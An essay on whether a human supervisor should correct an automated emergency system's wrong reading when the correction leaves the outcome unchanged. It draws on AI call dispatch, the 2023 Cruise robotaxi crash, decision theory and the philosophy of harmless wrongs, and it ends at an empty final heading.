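# The ethics of intervening in a live automated decision during an emergency without changing its outcome

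## The parts of an automated decision and the ways people can intervene

Automated systems now sort emergency calls, choose where driverless cars stop after a crash, and raise alarms when hospital patients get worse. People often watch these systems, and some of those people can intervene. Most writing on such interventions concerns machines that are about to do harm. A narrower problem arises when a machine has misread the event but is still doing what it should. Someone watching could correct the error during the emergency, although the correction would change neither the machine's action nor what happens to anyone. Scholars have written little on exactly this question, so an answer has to draw on related work in emergency dispatch, driverless cars, hospitals, schools, aviation, decision theory and moral philosophy.

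### The emergency call

Suppose that a system answers a city's emergency calls and dispatches ambulances by itself. A woman calls to say that her father has gone down and will not wake up. His heart has stopped, but the system labels the call "fall, unconscious". Its dispatch rules give that label the same top priority as a cardiac arrest, so it sends the fastest ambulance, as it would have under the correct label. A supervisor sees the label and, listening to the call, hears a neighbour counting chest compressions aloud. She concludes that this is a cardiac arrest. The ambulance is already on its way, but she could still change the label.

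A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can send help, guide the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and direct the caller to the nearest defibrillator, according to *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017). *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) explains that survival depends on early and correct recognition because recognition starts the telephone guidance. In an ordinary call, the man could die because of the wrong label, so the supervisor should correct it at once. To remove that reason, suppose that the neighbour is a nurse who needs no coaching, that there is no public defibrillator within reach, and that the ambulance crew will check for a pulse whatever the label. Help of this kind is plausible, since CPR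 was already in progress in 97 of the 936 arrests in *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*.

Human dispatchers also often mislabel cardiac arrests. They recognised 79% of the Swedish arrests. An English study, *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, cites earlier work in which call handlers missed from 3% to 62% of arrests. In its own sample of 184 patients, 72.8% of the arrests received the correct dispatch code. These mistakes are partly due to what callers report. According to *The inaugural European emergency medical dispatch conference*, a first description of a collapse, a seizure, chest pain or difficulty in breathing often hides the arrest.

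The system's independence goes beyond current practice. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of centres answering 911, the North American emergency number, are using, piloting or evaluating AI, but the 740 professionals who responded wanted it to start with routine work such as transcription and translation. The police chief Ramos writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that a dispatcher made entirely of software is "not here yet". New Orleans has come closest in one narrow respect. According to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*, an AI agent there answers when someone calls from within 200 metres of a car crash already in the dispatch system. If the agent confirms that the caller means the same crash, it tells them that the crash is already being handled and that anyone who was not involved and has nothing new to report may hang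 up. Officials say the city never uses the agent for life-threatening emergencies.

### Event, interpretation, decision, outcome

The emergency call has four parts. The *event* is what has happened (a man's heart has stopped). The *interpretation* is what the system classifies the event as (a fall). The *decision* is the action the system selects based on that interpretation (sending the fastest ambulance). The *outcome* is what happens to people and things as a result over a stated period, such as the time until the crew reaches the kitchen.

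A wrong interpretation can be harmless. Let *e* be the event, *i* the system's interpretation, *d* the decision and *o* the outcome. The system forms *i* from the evidence of *e* that reaches it, then applies a rule, *d* = *f*(*i*). The outcome depends on the event and the decision, *o* = *g*(*e*, *d*). In the emergency call, *f*(fall, unconscious) and *f*(cardiac arrest) give the same decision, to send the same ambulance. Swapping one label for the other therefore doesn't change *d*, and since *i* does not appear in *g*, it doesn't change *o* either. Such a change is an *outcome-neutral intervention*, which alters the interpretation and leaves the outcome as it would have been. In this example, the nurse and the crew's routine keep *i* out of *g*. Without them, the label would also affect the patient through the instructions that the caller does or does not hear.

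Real systems differ in how closely *f* ties the decision to the reading. In New Orleans, a reading of "same crash" produces one response and "different crash" another, so a misreading nearly always leads to a wrong decision. Seattle's arrangement is similar. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) describes software from the Danish company Corti that listens to every 911 medical call and prompts the dispatcher when it classes the problem as suitable for a nurse line, where callers may wait hours for an ambulance. The emergency call belongs with systems whose rules send many different readings to the same action, as they must when there are thousands of possible descriptions and only a handful of ambulances.

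European law also distinguishes classifying an emergency call from deciding how to respond to it. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced by AI Act Documents, lists software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls alongside software that dispatches responders or sets their priority. It treats either kind as high-risk, so a system that only classified calls would still fall under the Act.

### Five forms of intervention

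People can involve themselves in such a decision in at least five ways, which the table lists from least to most direct power over the action.

| Form | In the emergency call | Effect on the interpretation | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | The supervisor listens and reads the label | None | None |
| Annotating | She attaches a note: "probable cardiac arrest" | Changes it only if the system takes in the note | None, unless the changed reading calls for a different action |
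| Answering | The system asks whether the patient is breathing normally, and she replies "no" | Usually changes it | None, unless the changed reading calls for a different action |
| Overriding | She sends a different ambulance | None | Replaces it |
| Stopping | She halts the system and takes the call herself | None | Ends it |

Annotation covers two different acts. A note left in a log for someone to read later doesn't change the system's live reading, but a note that the system takes as input is a correction. A separate trial that began in Seattle in August 2026 is a clear example of the second. Ambulance crews there use a Corti app to transcribe their conversations with patients, and under the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) they review and correct the transcript before a language model extracts the medical details from it. Their corrections change the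 model's input, and treatment proceeds regardless.

Unlike annotating, answering provides information that the system has requested and may be waiting for. In remote assistance for driverless cars, a person elsewhere advises the vehicle without driving it, often by answering such requests. Silence is then not neutral, because it may cause the system to pause or fall back on a default.

Overriding and stopping change the action without correcting the system's reading. A supervisor who sends a different ambulance, or who halts the system with a kill switch, leaves "fall" on the screen. The AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, includes interpreting a high-risk system's output correctly, disregarding, overriding or reversing it, and interrupting the system with a stop button. The list has no separate item for correcting a reading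 while letting the action stand. These duties will apply to systems for emergency calls only from 2 December 2027, because an amendment to the Act, summarised in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), delayed them by sixteen months.

People can also suspend a whole system or halt it during a single call. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that in November 2026 experts called on Seattle to suspend its call-listening software until the city completes a public evaluation. They did so after it emerged that a 2019 memo warning of bias over accents, disabilities and race had gone unaddressed. A city can plan for such a suspension and put extra staff on the phones, but a supervisor who halts a system in the middle of a call has to replace it within seconds.

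Direct power over the action is a poor guide to influence. Seattle's dispatchers keep what a fire official calls "ultimate authority", and they face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Yet Beekman found that calls sent to the nurse line rose by 32% after the prompts began (Corti's news release had put the rise at 50%). Even if the prompts account for only part of that, they moved many patients from one service to another. Here a machine annotates for a person, the reverse of the supervisor's case, but in both cases whether a note is harmless depends on who or what reads it next.

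### Observers and operators

An *observer* can see the system's work but has no assigned authority over it. An *operator* has the job of assisting, correcting or stopping it. The supervisor in the emergency call is an operator. A visiting researcher with the same knowledge but read-only access would be an observer. He could see the label and alert the supervisor, but he could not alter the label or otherwise intervene in the system, and he would have no assigned responsibility for what it does.

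The difference depends on what the person is assigned to do, not on their skill. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight in general requires an organisation to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure. They also treat the positions in their scheme as roles, so one person may hold several. A dispatcher might be the operator for her own calls and only an observer of the calls at the next desk.

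A person needs more than authority to be able to act. Gaube and colleagues add skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with anyone else on duty. Coordination is easy to overlook. In their test case, a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. Two supervisors who both notice the word "fall" could each leave the response to the other, or both could start typing.

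### Oversight and direct control

The word "control" fits awkwardly when a supervisor changes a label and the system goes on doing exactly what it was doing before. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, which laws and standards tend to conflate. *Control* is operational, happens before or during the system's work, and aims to prevent failures. *Oversight* detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives against the next one, often afterwards. In active oversight, a person monitors the system in real time; passive oversight includes accident reports, audits and appeals. Oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some means of control.

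On these definitions, an outcome-neutral correction cannot count as control that averts harm in this call, because there is no harm to avert. It can record an error and help prevent a later one, which is oversight, and most oversight can wait until the call is over. Whether the label is a failure is debatable. Manheim and Homewood count something as a failure when it violates governance or ethical standards or inflicts real harm. The emergency call involves no harm, so the label is a failure only if the city requires accurate labelling as well as correct dispatch.

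How an automated system reads a situation matters at least as much as how it acts. Manheim and Homewood discuss a well-known model of decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which "orienting" roughly means interpreting the situation. They argue that schemes for grading machines by level of autonomy concentrate on deciding and acting, while the problems critics have found with those schemes mostly concern orienting. A supervisor who checks only which ambulance has left misses the interpretation behind that choice, which is harder to check.

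Gaube and colleagues draw the boundary differently and put real-time correction inside oversight. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, has a task layer, where the system and its users do the work, and an oversight layer around it. Overseers go round a loop:

1. They *monitor* the task layer for signs of trouble.
2. They *assess the risk* against the goals of oversight.
3. They *decide* what to do, and doing nothing is one of the options.
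4. They *intervene*, by correcting an output, say, or halting the process.

The oversight layer usually has several levels. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs. Systemic overseers, often developers, look at patterns over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. An overseer who finds a risk she cannot deal with can refer it to another level, and she can also pass on information that may help others judge the risk. For example, a radiologist who overrides a wrong scan result for one patient may report the pattern to the people responsible for the software.

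In the framework's terms, the supervisor has monitored the call and noticed that the label does not match the sounds on the line. She has assessed the risk and found that the mismatch poses no danger to this patient. She may correct the label, do nothing, or send the case to the systemic level, where a developer might discover that the software regularly treats "gone down" as a fall. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, correcting the label does nothing for this patient, but reporting the case may help later patients a good deal, including those with no nurse next door.

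### What an emergency adds

In an emergency, the supervisor doesn't have time to replay the call or ask a colleague before fixing the label. Late recognition of a cardiac arrest delays both the ambulance and the CPR instructions, and she isn't listening for harmful errors like this while she fixes a harmless one. Manheim and Homewood point out that active oversight works only where a person can understand the problem and act on it before the damage occurs.

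A supervisor also has only partial information. She works from the same confusing call as the machine, and she may be the one who is wrong. Alfsen and colleagues list the caller's emotional state and agonal breathing (gasping) among the factors that influence whether a dispatcher recognises a cardiac arrest. In the English study, the odds of recognition were about 0.29 times as high when the record included "breathing" as when it did not. Automatic deference to the machine isn't justified either, because Danish research cited by Beekman found that Corti's software detected arrests faster than human dispatchers but with more false positives. Gaube and colleagues include the risk of an incorrect intervention among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible.

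Decisions also differ in whether their effects can be reversed. Manheim and Homewood accept after-the-fact review for fraudulent payments because a bank can catch one the next day and reverse it, but nobody can reverse the death of a man in his kitchen. The AI Act's preamble, as given by AI Act Documents, similarly justifies the high-risk label for emergency-call systems on the ground that they make decisions in situations critical for life and health.

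### Three answers

What should the supervisor do about the word "fall" while the ambulance is on the road?

She might correct the label now, since it is false, she has the authority to change it, and the call is not over. If a second emergency comes in and the system looks for an ambulance to divert, it may take one assigned to a "fall" when it would not take one assigned to a cardiac arrest. She believes that the label makes no difference, but she cannot know what will happen before the call ends.

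She might leave the label alone and report it afterwards. She could be wrong, changing it would take her attention from a live call, and the developers can learn as much from a report the next day. Uncertainty about the future is also a reason to leave it alone, because a new label could trigger a software step she did not anticipate when the patient is already getting everything they need.

The city might instead give her only the power to stop the system. This limit would be built into her job before any call comes in, whereas a supervisor who chooses to wait could still have made the correction. The advantages are that she could not introduce a mistaken correction during a live emergency, and that she would only have to judge whether the action under way is dangerous enough to halt. In the emergency call it is not, so the wrong label would stand. If that label later led the system to take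 a dangerous action, she could not simply correct it. She would have to shut down the whole process and take over the call.

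## What it means to leave an outcome unchanged

The supervisor believes that changing "fall" to "cardiac arrest" would make no difference to the patient. That can mean she intends no change, expects none, or in fact causes none, and any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

### Intending, expecting and causing no change

Suppose the city adds a rule to its dispatch system under which a cardiac arrest gets a second crew whenever one is free, but a fall does not.

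One night the supervisor corrects the label only because she wants an accurate record. She knows the correction will make the system send a second crew, and it does. Her correction changes what happens to the patient, which she expected but did not intend.

On another night she wants the second crew. Her screen shows every other ambulance in use, so she expects a new label to change nothing, but she enters it anyway in case it does. Ten seconds later a crew comes free and the system sends it. This time she expected no change, but she hoped for one and caused it.

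On a third night she wants a second crew to attend, sees that one is free and expects it to go. Its ambulance has a flat tyre and never leaves the station, so the patient gets the same help he would have had under the old label, although she intended and expected a different outcome.

Whether an intervention is outcome-neutral depends on what it causes, not on what the supervisor intends or expects. Determining this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe. During the call, the supervisor can rely only on her expectation. Her intention matters more to people who later judge her conduct. Whether an act that makes no difference can be wrong is a separate moral question.

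Expecting no change can mean two things. She may be almost certain that the label does nothing, or she may think it has a 5% chance of saving a minute and a 5% chance of losing one, so that the average effect is zero. In the second case, she has a one-in-ten chance of altering what happens to the patient. Someone who says a correction "shouldn't matter" could mean either.

### Readings that lead to the same action

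Decision theorists call a rule such as *d* = *f*(*i*) a policy. Two interpretations are *action-equivalent* when the policy gives the same action for both (*f*(*i*₁) = *f*(*i*₂)). A policy therefore sorts the possible interpretations into groups, each with its own action. In the original emergency call, "fall, unconscious" and "cardiac arrest" are in the same group, and "sprained ankle" is in another. A correction changes the decision if it moves the interpretation into a different group, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

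The American decision theorist Ronald Howard gave a way to price such corrections in 1966. The *value of information* is the improvement a person can expect from choosing after learning something rather than before:

*V* = E[max over *d* of E(*u* | *d*, *s*)] − max over *d* of E(*u* | *d*)

Here *u* is a score for how well things turn out, *s* is the new information, and E is an average weighted by probability. If the best decision is the same whatever *s* turns out to be, the two terms are equal and *V* is zero, which means the information has no value for that decision, though it may be true and important in other ways.

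To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that, given the sounds on the line, there is a 40% chance of a cardiac arrest and a 60% chance of a faint. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and allow for other patients who might need the ambulance.

| What has happened | Fastest ambulance | Ordinary ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest (40%) | 30 | 10 |
| Faint (60%) | 95 | 90 |

Without further information, sending the fastest ambulance scores 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 95 = 69 on average, and sending the ordinary one scores 58. A dispatcher who knew which case it was before deciding would send the fastest ambulance in both cases and still average 69. The value of that information is therefore 69 − 69 = 0.

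The second decision is whether to send the second crew. Suppose that sending it adds 10 points in a cardiac arrest, when extra hands help, and loses 4 points in a faint, because the crew is missing elsewhere. Sending it without knowing the truth gains 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 points on average. Someone who knew the truth would send it only to the cardiac arrest and gain 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. Knowing the truth therefore adds 2.4 points to this decision, although it added nothing to the first.

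Two readings are equivalent for a whole system only if every rule that uses them gives the same result for both. Adding a rule can split a group of equivalent readings but cannot merge two groups. A supervisor who knows how the system picks ambulances, but not how it assigns second crews, will wrongly conclude that correcting the label would not change the outcome. Once she knows both rules, she has a reason to correct it, provided she is sure enough to justify the risk of being wrong.

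Howard's measure also assumes a person who is free to choose the best action, whereas a machine follows its rule even when the rule is bad. If the city's system never sent second crews under any label, correcting the label would change nothing, although the patient would still be better off with a second crew. To send one, the supervisor would have to override the decision.

### The Cruise crash

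A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, misread a crash in San Francisco in two ways, and only one of the mistakes affected what it did next. Cruise (2024) later released two investigations together, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultants Exponent.

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. She crossed the lane of the approaching Cruise car, which was unoccupied, and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

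Investigators disagree about how avoidable that second impact was. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that by Exponent's figures the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane.

The car then stopped. Its next response depended partly on which side of the car Cruise's software determined had been hit. The woman was so low and so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, the laser sensors it used to locate objects. Only a raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and classified the frontal collision as a side collision. This triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over into the outermost lane, instead of an emergency stop.

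| Seconds after the car touched her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It moved off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggered another stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest |

It had dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived, with serious injuries.

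In the last second or so before impact, the software also classified the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently, and otherwise as an unknown object. Exponent found that this error did not affect the response after the collision, because the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. "Unknown object" and "pedestrian" were therefore action-equivalent for that decision, while "front" and "side" were not. Correcting the object label would have changed nothing for the woman, but correcting the impact label in time would have spared her the dragging.

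The two errors were closely related, however. The software had been tracking her badly, which also led it to put her in the wrong place. An engineer who dismissed the flickering label because the rule treats both labels alike would have been right about the label but missed a sign of the dangerous fault.

The difference between "front" and "side" also depended on the car's map. When the car first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end. It moved on because its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was under either reading, and mistaking the collision for a side impact might have been harmless. Whether two readings lead to the same outcome can depend on data that nobody watching the collision would think to check.

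### What the remote staff could see

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Scottsdale, Arizona, monitored its cars and suggested routes when one got stuck, according to Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*. Their role in choosing routes made them operators rather than just observers. Other companies still depend on such staff, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report of an investigation it opened in February 2026.

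Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second video. Mathews reports that by the time it appeared on their screens, the car had already labelled the crash a side collision and begun to pull over. According to Koopman, they had a live connection, with slightly delayed sound and pictures, within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging her.

It is less clear what the team understood. A Cruise employee interviewed members of the team about a week later and took notes. One remembered seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet, and seeing and hearing the bumps. Another remembered that the car was already pulling over. Koopman infers that the team seems to have known about the dragging almost at once. But both accounts are compatible with seeing the car move without realising that someone was under it. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either person, because one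 declined and the other did not reply.

Remote staff had no time to correct the car's reading of the crash before the car moved. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, and only 1.83 seconds passed between the first contact and the pullover. Exponent cites research in which drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Remote staff would have needed at least as long, even with a perfect view of the crash and a button to change the reading to "front".

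Remote operators might have shortened the dragging, but probably not by much. An operator who connected at five seconds and responded in two would have sent a command at seven, when the car had already been slowing for more than a second. An earlier connection would have left more time. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance before moving. That wait would have let the operators question the car's reading before it acted. Under Cruise's design, they could only watch the pullover or try to cut it short.

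### The recall

A month after the crash, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

An engineer can get that result in two ways. The software could learn to recognise a frontal collision with someone lying on the ground. Or it could keep misclassifying such collisions, with a new rule that kept the car still whether the label was "front" or "side", making the two labels action-equivalent. Cruise did not say which it had done. The two repairs would have been equally good for the woman under the car, but they are quite different for an operator, because after the second the label could still be wrong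 and correcting it would no longer change the car's next move.

A software update can therefore make a harmless misreading dangerous, or a dangerous one harmless, without changing the label on the screen. An operator who learned the rules before the recall would have had to learn them again, but few did because Cruise later closed its business. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, ended its investigation in January 2025 (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

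### How finely to describe the outcome

Whether an outcome has changed depends on when someone checks and how much detail they include. At 1.8 seconds after the impact, the car was stationary with a woman beneath it, as it would have been after an emergency stop. The side-collision label would have seemed harmless to anyone who ended the comparison there, but it was clearly harmful seven seconds later.

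A coarse description can make two different outcomes look the same. Early on 3 October, before Cruise's press team knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, it drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel found that staff kept giving reporters this line into that afternoon, after senior members of the team had learned that it was false. An analyst at California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, has stated that a Cruise manager said by telephone that day that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance. If the outcome is described as "the car hit her and stopped", the crash with the dragging and the crash without it have the same outcome.

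Actions can also be described too coarsely. The car made its last stop because her body was interfering with a wheel. The software registered this as a fault in the car's motion and never recognised a person. The fault reading and a correct reading both call for a stop, but Koopman notes that this kind of fault makes the car slow down gradually. It took three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph, although it had earlier stopped from 18.6 mph in less than two. With someone under the wheels, a gradual stop could mean that the car travels several feet further.

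No level of detail in describing an outcome is right for every purpose. At the finest level, every intervention changes something, if only the electrical state of a computer, so the idea of an outcome-neutral correction becomes useless. A sensible test is whether the description distinguishes results that the people affected have reason to care about. "Ambulance sent" is too vague if one ambulance takes four minutes and another takes nine. Arrival times usually don't need to be recorded to the second, because hardly anyone needs to distinguish an arrival at 9.41 and 12 seconds from one at 9.41 and 13 seconds.

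### Logs, training and other agencies

The problem is harder when a system keeps a log. The log records the system's exact interpretation, so two different interpretations always produce different logs. If every entry counts as part of the outcome, changing "fall" to "cardiac arrest" always changes the outcome, and no correction can leave it unchanged. If no entry counts, a false record is harmless by definition, which is hard to accept given what followed the Cruise crash.

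Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and a second report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission, although the company did send the regulator a video that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. NHTSA also imposed a consent order over the incomplete reports.

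This paperwork could not change the woman's injuries, but it could affect other people, because Cruise's driverless cars kept running with the faulty software for more than three weeks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit on 24 October, complaining that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement at their first meeting. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. A full account on the first day would at least have given the regulators a reason to act, though nobody can show that it would have taken the cars off the road sooner.

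Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it a minor collision, and about 20 people joined the initial response. At 11.31 p.m. the team raised the rating to the most serious category and paged up to 200 more. The car had finished moving by then, so the rating could no longer affect its behaviour, but it determined how many people at Cruise were looking for the cause.

A record is therefore part of the outcome when someone will act on it, and how far to trace those actions depends on the claim being made. The supervisor can truthfully say that her correction changes nothing for this patient before the crew arrives, but she cannot infer from this that it changes nothing for the hospital that receives him or for the city official who counts cardiac arrests and decides where to put defibrillators.

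Her correction may also reach the system's developers, and its effect then depends on how the software stores it. If the log keeps both labels, the developers can use the misheard call to train the next version. If the new label overwrites the old one, the system will appear to have recognised the cardiac arrest, and the log will contain no record of the mistake. The man in the kitchen gets the same ambulance either way, but the way the correction is stored may affect which ambulance is sent when a later caller says that someone has "gone down".

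## Whether an intervention that changes nothing can be wrong

Suppose that correcting "fall" to "cardiac arrest" really does leave the outcome alone. The same ambulance arrives at the same minute, and the man on the kitchen floor has the same chance of living under either label. A short argument then seems to settle whether the supervisor may make the correction:

1. An act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
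2. An outcome-neutral intervention leaves no one worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Therefore an outcome-neutral intervention is not wrong.

This *neutrality argument* is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion also applies to dishonest changes. If the supervisor changed "fall" to "stroke", knowing that to be false, and the same ambulance still came, the argument would imply that she did nothing wrong. People who are happy to let her make an honest correction may hesitate to accept that.

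One well-known objection to premise 1 does little to weaken the argument here. In a talk on future generations, the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a policy can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody, as when the people who suffer under it would never have existed under the alternative. A defender can revise the premise to say that an act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. An outcome-neutral correction doesn't make the outcome worse, so the conclusion still follows. The defender has more difficulty with acts that seem wrong even though they leave the outcome unchanged.

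### A trespass that leaves no trace

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, quoted in Healey's *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (2017), asks you to imagine that he takes a nap in your bed while you are out. He lets himself into your home with burglary keys that don't damage the locks, wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, is too light to wear out the mattress, and leaves everything clean. He has not made you worse off, yet most people think he has wronged you. If they are right, premise 1 is false.

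In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) explains such wrongs by individual sovereignty, the idea that each person has a sphere in which they answer only to themselves. He offers this as a limit on state power, to replace John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, finds some truth in both principles but accepts neither as a test of what the criminal law should forbid. The verdict on the nap doesn't depend on that dispute, because someone can think the nap wrongs the householder and still doubt that the police should be involved.

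Courts have long treated entering someone's land without permission as a legal wrong, even when it does no harm. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man took a surveyor onto someone else's unfenced land and measured part of it, claiming it as his own, but marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge told the jury that this was no trespass. The appeal court disagreed, holding that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that the damage affects only how much the intruder has to pay. But according to *Property and Projection*, two courts refused to help owners whose buildings had images projected onto them, because light is intangible and the projections caused no economic harm.

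Changing a label without permission falls somewhere between what the surveyor does and what the projectionist does. The edit does not damage the machine, but unlike a beam of light, it remains after the person has gone. The supervisor's case differs from both because the city gave her the authority to change labels. An observer who got around his read-only access and entered "cardiac arrest" would be much closer to Ripstein's intruder in the hairnet, even if the label was right and the ambulance kept to its route. The same edit can therefore be wrong or proper depending on whether the person making it has the authority to do so.

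The emergency cannot excuse an intervention that the observer knows will not change the outcome, because such an intervention is not needed to save anyone. Oberdiek (2024), in *The Trouble with Trespass*, argues that people who enter another's property out of necessity should not be liable to the owner, and a similar argument could excuse a person who broke into a dispatch system to save a life. An observer who wrongly believed that the label would prevent the man from getting an ambulance would therefore have a better excuse than one who knew it would make no difference.

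### What consequentialists can reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can deny that the nap is wrong and explain why it seems wrong. A rule against entering other people's homes does so much good that people are wise to condemn every breach, including the rare harmless one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* describes the distinction this reply relies on, between a criterion of rightness (what makes acts right) and a decision procedure (how people should choose). Some utilitarians use this distinction to defend Mill's principle, though critics doubt that the two can be separated so neatly.

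This reply preserves premise 1, but the supervisor would have no use for the neutrality argument during the call. A city will probably do better if its supervisors never enter labels they believe are false than if they enter them whenever they expect no harm, because some of those expectations will be wrong. She should then follow that rule during the call, even though the neutrality argument might still be correct as a theory of rightness.

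Another reply is that the nap does set back an interest, though an unusual one. The philosopher David Owens suggests that people have an interest in it being true that others wrong them by using their property without consent. Healey objects that this explains nothing. He compares it to saying that a woman wrongs a man on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because he has an "interest" in her not singing. Anyone who claimed this would have to show how the song makes the man's life worse, and Owens has the same difficulty with the nap.

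Healey is more sympathetic to the idea that people have an interest in controlling what happens to their property, regardless of the other consequences. On this view, the nap in Ripstein's example sets back that interest, so it does not refute premise 1. But premise 2 is then false for any edit made without the permission of whoever controls the system, because that person loses some control and is worse off in that respect.

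Healey, however, doubts that an uninvited nap in someone's house must damage an interest to be wrong. He draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. On Rahul Kumar's reading, such principles set out what people may legitimately expect of one another. A householder's interests in privacy and autonomy justify the rule against entering, and a breach of that rule wrongs the householder even if it does no damage. This seems the most convincing account of the nap because it gives interests a role without requiring every breach to damage them. It also applies equally well to people who depend on something that has been tampered with but don't own it.

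### Risks that come to nothing

Rowe's paper *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022) is about pure risk, a risk that never turns into harm. In one example, a drunk driver, Beth, narrowly misses Adam, who never learns of it. Beth seems to have wronged Adam, even though he walks home exactly as he would have otherwise. Philosophers disagree about why, and the correct explanation determines which premise of the neutrality argument fails.

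Rowe argues that a risk cannot itself be a harm, because it doesn't interfere with the interests of the person exposed to it, though imposing it may still be wrongful. He imagines that Beth points a gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine, so that the gun fires if a particular ball comes up. It is hard to say when she starts to harm him. Any time before she switches the machine on seems too early, and if the ball comes up, the case no longer involves only risk. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, similarly concludes that risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most, so its moral importance must lie elsewhere. If Rowe and Bowen are right, an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off, and premise 1 is false.

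Others think that the risk does harm Adam. Stefansson (2024) defends this view for objective risks in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, given a suitable understanding of probability. Placani (2016) argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that deliberately exposing people to risk without their consent can set back their interest in dignity. Zhou argues in *Undesirably risky affairs* that unwanted exposure to risk can be a harm because people desire to avoid it, but concedes that this is a minority view in the literature.

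Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead. As Jotwell (2013) summarises his view, a risk can limit a person's options without their noticing, just as traps laid where they might walk can. The reviewer replies that many risks don't remove any options and only make a bad result more likely.

If any of these accounts is right, Beth's case does not refute premise 1, but premise 2 becomes doubtful. Exposing the patient to risk would itself leave him worse off, even if the ambulance arrives on time. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) distinguishes the claim that risk itself makes a life go worse from the claim that risk is bad because of its consequences, such as fear. Only the first claim could apply to an unconscious patient.

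One of the neutrality argument's premises is therefore false either way, unless the intervention carried no risk. Few live edits are free of risk. Even an edit whose possible gains and losses cancel out on average puts the patient at risk of a delay.

The risk in correcting the label doesn't make the correction wrong, because leaving the label alone is risky too, and the supervisor has to do one or the other. The correction is wrong only if its risk is unreasonable. Negligence law uses the same standard but lets people sue only if they were harmed. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) proposes to abolish that requirement and let people sue over any foreseeable, unreasonable risk. Under such a rule, a supervisor who listened to the call before correcting the label would not be liable, but one who typed the same words while reading her messages might be.

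### Small corrections in large numbers

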